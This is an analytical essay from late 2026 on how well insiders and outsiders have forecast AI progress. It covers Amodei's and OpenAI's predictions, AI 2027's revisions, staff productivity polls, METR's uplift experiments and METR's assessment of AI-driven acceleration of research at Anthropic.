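AI has come closest to meeting Anthropic's definition in mathematics, where it has now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. But proofs are easy to check, and Anthropic predicted Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Anthropic's prediction is for the first half of that year and requires more than AI research. It will probably fail, but Greenblatt's 6% estimate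 looks more likely to be too low than it did when he made it.

### The share of code written by AI

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that within a year it "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

In November 2025, Greenblatt believed that the first part hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. If "the code" means all the code that programmers write, the prediction was wrong. At Anthropic, AI was probably writing a majority of the code that engineers added to the permanent code base, and a larger share of single-use scripts.

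The result can depend on which code is counted. Suppose AI writes 750 of the 1,000 lines a company adds to its permanent code base in a day, and 2,900 of the 3,000 lines in its throwaway scripts. AI has then written 75% of the permanent code but 91% of all the code. Amodei didn't specify which he meant, so a dispute about Anthropic's own code has no clear answer.

The second part is harder still to score, because "may" doesn't specify a probability. Having AI write a large share of the code also saves less work than it might seem to. Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn of 2025 that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was writing much of their code. Amodei's prediction was about writing code, which AI had almost taken over, but many listeners thought he was predicting how much work AI could replace.

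### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI set two goals with target dates. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, who leads the company's research, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

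On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first goal. The company defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The published evidence shows heavy use of agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) added that in June the agents' total was still below the human total. OpenAI sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research. Use had grown across the phases, but agents rarely did high-level planning. That fits the idea of an intern, though hours of effort don't measure how much of the work was good.

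OpenAI's later figures on success are less favorable. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's estimates varied greatly by type of work, with 79% success for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

A rough calculation extends this to longer tasks. If the success rate on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it reached 35% in about July. Success on the longer tasks reached 35% in October, so doubling the length of a task delayed that level of success by about three months. At that rate, agents would reach 35% on tasks of two to four working days in about April 2027. When OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents were probably failing at most such tasks without help.

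OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for help, so needing correction doesn't refute the claim. But OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result, and nobody outside the company has checked that result. The fairest conclusion is that OpenAI met the goal by its own measurements.

The March 2028 goal is not yet due. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, and says it is making strong progress. A goal like this isn't quite a forecast, because a company can move staff and chips toward whatever it has promised. Meeting the goal would show that OpenAI can carry out a plan, which is different from predicting what the whole field will do.

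### What outsiders got wrong

The expert panel LEAP allows a direct test because its members gave numerical forecasts. In the survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

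On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median and nearly matched the other two groups' medians, with more than seven months to go.

The forecasts were too cautious even without that result. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April 20 and the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate from 2025. METR had since published a faster doubling time of about 131 days for the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon grew as quickly, extending that trend would have given 5.8 hours. Panelists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the median forecast was less accurate than extending the faster trend.

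With inside information, an Anthropic employee could have beaten the panel here without any talent for forecasting. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February or earlier. Outsiders knew from Anthropic's announcement that the model was strong, but they had no METR score for it.

The median expert's forecast of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon also looks doubtful. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the May result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

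A more dramatic surprise came in mathematics. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026.

The experts did quite well on the question as asked, scoring (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, but their timing was much worse. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the event is equally likely each year, and it happened in roughly the first year and a half. Most of them probably expected the chance to rise over time, so their estimate for 2026 was probably even lower. Scoring a forecast with a long deadline can miss this kind of error, because an event that happens 14 years early counts the same as one that happens on the last day.

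Not every outsider's forecast was too slow. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon. By March she thought that was much too low, but it came close to METR's November figure of up to 27 hours for public models. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the close match may be partly luck, but her January forecast now looks more accurate than her March view.

thezvi complained in November that many outsiders were only now making changes that they should have made months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going. On the speed of research inside Anthropic, that criticism is fair. But someone who had believed everything the companies said would also have expected AI to write 90% of all code by September 2025.

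### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The AI Futures Project's published revisions to AI 2027 show how a careful outsider's forecast moves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work at OpenAI, but by 2025 he no longer had access to its models. In AI 2027, AI automates coding in 2027 and superintelligence follows later that year.

In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still". Many readers had taken 2027 as their median. Eli Lifland, his co-author, had put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030. Their forecasting model gave December 2028, but he distrusted it and had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify.

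The shift to later dates came in December 2025, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new forecasting model that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The forecasters had mainly changed how they calculated how much AI helps research before it can replace human coders, and concluded that they had overestimated it. Little of the difference came from new evidence.

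They moved back toward earlier dates in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these medians for an "automated coder", defined as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software engineering:

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

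This time new evidence played a large part. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and the two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling. About a third of his 18-month shift therefore came from a guess about what the milestone requires.

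The scenario has held up better than these swings suggest. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace it described, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. By July, newer data suggested 75%. That is a respectable result for a detailed story many people dismissed as science fiction, though Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's review of Anthropic.

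The December revision now looks like a step in the wrong direction, but it was reasonable. The authors believed they had found a flaw in their method, and they accepted a result that Kokotajlo said clashed with his intuition.

### Narrow abilities and broad economic change

Outsiders have been most clearly wrong about AI's performance on tests and problems with checkable answers. This doesn't show that they are also wrong about jobs, economic growth or the date of AGI.

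Forecasts of broad change have often erred the other way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists, whose job involves much more than reading scans.

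The same distinction applies to more recent forecasts. Amodei's forecast of how much code AI would write was closer to the truth than a listener's expectation that AI would replace most programmers by the end of 2025. His January 2026 projection that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish reaches its deadline next month, and OpenAI's success rates make it look doubtful for large parts of the job.

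LEAP's members seem to treat forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of its effects separately. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Over nine months in which AI kept beating expectations, the average among experts who answered both times rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The forecasters may be underestimating AI's effects as they underestimated its abilities, or they may be right that abilities take a long time to change an economy. Nobody can score these forecasts or the ones about growth in 2030 yet.

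### A short and biased record

| Forecast | Made in | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | | |
| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | March 2025 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | March 2025 | Missed for code in general, disputed for Anthropic's own |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2025 | Disputed, with no agreed measure |
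| OpenAI: research intern by September 2026 | October 2025 | Met, by OpenAI's measurements |
| OpenAI: automated researcher by March 2028 | October 2025 | Not yet due |
| **Outsiders** | | |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Missed |
| LEAP experts: 60% chance of AI help with a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 2025 | Happened in 2026 |
| Greenblatt: 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 | November 2025 | Not yet due |
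| LEAP experts: 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Nearly reached in May |

The table has far too few results to rank the two groups. On even-odds questions, it takes about 50 independent results to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. These results also aren't independent, since the same burst of progress in checkable work caused most of the outsiders' errors. And the two groups answered different questions. The table has no resolved question for which both an insider and an outsider gave a probability.

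The predictions that get attention are also a biased sample. Suppose 200 people each make a bold prediction that has a 10% chance of coming true. About 20 will be right, so an admirer or a critic can make the group look accurate or inaccurate by choosing which predictions to cite. Journalists quote chief executives who give startling dates, and rarely go back to an engineer who correctly expected an ordinary year. Companies that predict nothing can't be wrong, which is why Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

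In hindsight, it is easy to pick winners among older forecasts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, people who based their dates on the brain's computing power, including Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, look good compared with their contemporaries. But in 1988 Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both settled on the late 2020s.

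Legg's current forecast of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 is close to the one he made a decade before he helped found DeepMind in 2010, so he didn't get that date from inside access to unreleased models. He may well turn out to be right.

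## How reliable are employees' reports that AI speeds up their work?

Employees' reports are good evidence that AI speeds up work at frontier companies, but they don't reliably show by how much. In October 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. Surveys with more careful questions get answers closer to twofold. Even a large personal gain speeds up a whole company by much less.

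The size of the gain matters because the shortest timelines assume that AI will soon speed up AI research, which outsiders can't observe. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026) gave a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if a credible measurement convinced him of a true fourfold gain, his median wait for AI that can automate coding would fall from 4 years to about 1.3. That reduction of about 2.7 years is about 13 times the 2.5 months of foresight that his colleague Buck Shlegeris expects from a job at a frontier company.

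### Anthropic's surveys and polls

Anthropic has asked its staff several times, in different ways, about the help they get from AI. The 2025 figures below come from a Romanian news report, HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. The February productivity figures come from Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and those for Mythos 5 and October come from The Indian Express.

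| Date | Model | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models of the time | 132 engineers and researchers | How Claude changes their work | 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | 15 thought it unlikely, after follow-ups, and one never answered directly |
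| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 20 staff | Productivity gain | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 staff, in a Slack poll | Productivity gain | Geometric mean 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | Productivity gain | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's most capable internal model | Staff using the model, in informal Slack polls | Productivity gain | About 12x |

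A geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, so a few very large answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary mean. For answers of 2x and 8x, the geometric mean is 4x and the ordinary mean is 5x.

The steep rise across the last four rows may partly reflect changes in samples and methods. The February figure is an arithmetic mean, while the April figure is a geometric mean. The later polls covered people using the strongest model, who may have been its keenest users. The wording of the questions is also uncertain. When Greenblatt wrote in April, Anthropic had published almost nothing about what it had asked, though it added some details in the system card for Opus 4.7. Press accounts of the October result also differ. The Indian Express reports that staff felt 12 times as productive on average, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports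 that they worked up to 12 times faster.

According to Infobae, METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

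### METR's criticisms of the February survey

Anthropic asked the February question about replacing a researcher to judge whether Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The model already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this, so the company based its conclusion mainly on the 16 employees' answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

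The most cautious answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. The survey's title included the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

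Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

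METR also criticized the small sample. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say no, as many as 18% of the staff could still disagree without the result being surprising. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR based this on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research.

METR feared that this survey would make AI look weaker than it was, while critics of the productivity polls mostly fear that those polls make it look stronger. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by discounting everything employees say by the same amount.

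### What happened when METR timed people

METR's skepticism about self-reports comes partly from its own experiment in early 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

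The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But they took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown is out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the error in how they judged their own speed may have lasted longer. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast, so they overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4x and 12x by the same factor would give 2.7x and 8x. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI agents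 than those programmers had, but they are also judging their own company's product.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% among the ten programmers who returned from the first study, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new recruits, AI cut task time by 4%, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

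These figures probably underestimate the savings, because the study tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. To see the effect, suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a speed-up of 1.9. If the programmer holds back the long task, the study will measure no speed-up.

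METR has since given all participants the same task, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). They had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

Everyone in this pilot worked with AI, so it can't show the total gain, but it does allow a rough check on the growth in Anthropic's polls. Staff reported a gain of about 6x with Mythos 5, which shares an underlying model with Fable 5, compared with 2x to 2.5x with Opus 4.6. That implies an improvement by a factor of 2.4 to 3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5, compared with 1.8 in the pilot. One task is weak evidence, but staff may be overstating the growth in AI's help as well as its size.

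### Speed and value

People can be right about how much faster they work and still overstate how much more they achieve. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but might never have built it without AI. More than a quarter of the work that Anthropic's staff did with Claude in 2025 was work they would not otherwise have done, though some of it may have been valuable.

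From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly outside frontier companies, about how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 experiment to distrust their impressions, or AI may help less with the work they do.

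METR looked closely at seven survey respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, which is a weakness of the survey. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more soberly than the person doing the work.

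OpenAI took another approach and asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That implies a team of ten would be about as well off with six people and the agents as with ten people and no agents, a gain of 10/6, or about 1.7x. Researchers who believed in a twelvefold gain should have been willing to give up 92% of the team. The trade was hypothetical, and a team that lost frontier agents might still have had older ones. Even so, the result falls within METR's range of 1.4 to 2.

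### From one person's speed to a company's

Suppose AI makes some of a job faster and leaves the rest alone. If f is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If 40% of the work becomes 12 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.6 + 0.033), or about 1.6.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That part goes 4 times faster | That part goes 12 times faster | That part takes no time |
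|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 20 |

In the 40% case, the work that AI doesn't help with grows from 60% of the researcher's time to about 95%. A better model then makes little difference unless it can help with that work too. The formula holds the mix of tasks fixed, so it leaves out any benefit from switching to work that AI has sped up.

If staff meant that they were 12 times as productive in their whole job, this step is unnecessary, but another one remains. AI research also depends on the computing power available for experiments, and faster staff don't create any more of it. Greenblatt's estimate takes "4x" in its strongest sense, in which AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. He models the result as:

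research speed-up = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a fourfold labor speed-up makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt also thinks only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). He considers any exponent on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

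| Labor speed-up | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's own guess in April) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (Anthropic's April poll) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 (Anthropic's October polls) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

The October polls are therefore compatible with either a modest or a dramatic acceleration, even if every employee answered accurately. If AI's help to staff were the only cause of the doubling in pace that METR estimates at Anthropic, the middle exponent would imply a labor speed-up of about 5.3 times.

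In April, Anthropic used a very different conversion, writing that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would require an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it was seeing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic's private central estimate of the overall speed-up was just below 2x, although staff had reported an uplift of only about 6x with Mythos 5. Anthropic's conversion was probably far too conservative, unless something other than staff productivity caused most of the speed-up.

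### What the companies' own records show

Google DeepMind has reported much less acceleration than Anthropic has. In October 2026 it said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet"). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

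A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases". Both statements can be true. AI might be doing a large share of the work needed to keep progress steady, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or the lab may have started to benefit only recently. But an outsider who heard only the first statement would have a very different picture of the company from one who heard only the second.

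OpenAI's records show much more research activity. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August, but Help Net Security notes that researchers also had more computing power. Even the researchers can't easily tell how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the added computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

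### Naam's case against the benchmarks

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, uses such records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. He uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything as detailed.

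Naam is almost certainly right that real work is harder than METR's tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's researchers acknowledging this. In their tests, little changes unless the AI changes it, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and resources are seldom scarce.

The size of the gap is more debatable. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose work METR times. That could explain most of the gap at a 50% success rate, where METR's figure for the best public models is roughly ten times OpenAI's. At an 80% success rate, the gap is about three times as large, so benchmarks seem to mislead most about reliability.

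A constant gap would also only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam's case for much slower progress therefore depends on the gap continuing to widen, and OpenAI's data are mixed on whether it will. Doubling the length of a task lowered its agents' success rate by only about as much as three months of progress raised it, which implies a pace as fast as METR's trend. Researchers have also been giving agents more complex work, which could hold down the measured success rate even as the agents improve.

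Agents can save time even when they often fail. Suppose a researcher has a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes briefing an agent and checking its work. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher redoes the task from scratch after each failure, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. The researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. A twelvefold speedup on tasks like this would require an average of 15 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes spent briefing and checking.

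## What did independent evaluators find when they were let inside?

Evaluators at METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. They published this result on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, but changed their minds after 11 weeks with the company's internal data. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether inside information changes an outsider's mind. Readers have to take much of the finding on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

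*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, gives good reasons for METR's initial skepticism. Each advance in AI tends to be harder to find than the last, and past progress has relied on ever more computing power. To double its overall pace of progress without growing its computing power faster, a company would need a remarkable increase in something else, such as the amount of research work it can do.

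### Terms of access

Four METR researchers carried out the assessment between August 12 and October 29. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what they could see:

- index and benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount that AI agents spent on them
- the history of how efficiently Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning turned computing power into ability
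- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- computing power used for training, by area
- surveys of staff, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR and Anthropic agreed beforehand on a wide scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld data it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, met METR's team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. Outsiders would struggle to make sense of a company's records in 11 weeks without such help, but relying on it meant that the evaluators learned how to interpret the evidence partly from the people they were evaluating.

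Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its own findings depended on it. METR was also free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, which Anthropic couldn't change even if it redacted the evidence for them.

METR had worked on similar terms for its May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information such as how staff used them. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report.

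METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse to give it access again.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

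acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In April, Anthropic estimated that its models had been gaining 13.6 points a year before Mythos Preview. If METR's baseline was about the same, the models have since gained about 26 points a year.

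Besides its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3. The confidence interval covers statistical noise in the index scores. The wider range is METR's judgment about the underlying pace, including the possibility that the index is misleading. METR wrote that it "would not be surprised" by a figure near either end of the wider range, which is a looser claim than a 95% interval. News accounts often confuse the two ranges. The Indian Express quotes only the confidence interval, while other accounts give only the wider range.

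| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress in a year, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's judgment | 1.3 | 16 |
| Low end of the index's interval | 1.5 | 18 |
| Central index estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| High end of the index's interval | 2.8 | 34 |
| High end of METR's judgment | 3 | 36 |

Even the low end is a real acceleration. The top of the range would mean three years of progress in one.

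METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that almost every version still gave a figure of about two. These checks make it unlikely that one odd model or a convenient choice of formula produced the result, but they can't detect a problem that affects all the benchmarks.

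Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an index had been rising by 12 points a year. Ten months after the pace changes, the best released model scores 17 points above the starting level, which equals 20.4 points a year, or 1.7 times the old pace. Two months later, an unreleased model scores 23 points above the starting level, so the pace over the full year is 1.9 times the old one. METR fitted its estimate to many models instead of comparing two points, but the newer models raised the estimate in the same way.

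The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small relative to the uncertainty, and both figures are inside METR's interval. On their own, the secret scores added little to what Anthropic had already published about the size of the acceleration, but they are more useful for judging whether it has lasted.

### One big model or a lasting change?

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the same scores differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Ord estimated that, after allowing for such a jump, Anthropic's progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

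By a rough calculation, one unusually large model could account for most of the gap between Ord's estimate and METR's. The old trend was 13.6 points a year. Progress at 1.9 times that pace adds 25.8 points in a year, and progress at 1.4 times adds 19, a difference of 6.8 points. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, according to Anthropic's own figures.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company's total computing power could grow at its usual rate while the company concentrates more of it on a single model.

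Anthropic's later models should help to settle the question. They should gain about 19 points a year from Mythos Preview's level if Ord is right, and about 26 if METR is right. After six months the two predictions differ by only 3.5 points, which is less than the jump itself, so three more models were unlikely to be decisive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* goes too far in treating these models as ruling out a single jump.

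Buck Shlegeris, who had not worked on the report, replied that index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR wrote that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so Ord's objection may target the weakest part of the case. But outsiders can't test Shlegeris's reply because it depends on evidence they can't see. For them, 1.4 remains a reasonable estimate, which is within METR's own wider range.

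### Why METR credits AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. A burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought none of these could explain why it had lasted a year. The timing also fits, because the faster pace began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. In interviews, researchers said AI was speeding up work in their own areas. One said that colleagues had found promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

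Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a separate Anthropic index that grades AI's role in tasks from 0, where it plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely on its own. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's measured research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached level 5 in any area. This matches what staff told METR, that AI mostly helps researchers and rarely makes large contributions alone.

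The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. If the pace then stayed at 1.9 while AI's share of the extra speed grew to 80%, those other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's help increased, which would be a coincidence. The pace may instead have been rising all year, which a single straight line through the scores would hide. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen recently, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

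### The search for bottlenecks

If AI progress doubled its pace and then held steady, a milestone ten years away at the old pace would still be about five years away. A doubling alone would therefore not bring superintelligence within a year or two. The shortest forecasts assume that the pace keeps rising, with each better model doing more of the work on the next. If progress ran at twice the old pace for six months, then at four, eight and sixteen times the old pace in successive six-month periods, the same ten years of progress would take just over 20 months.

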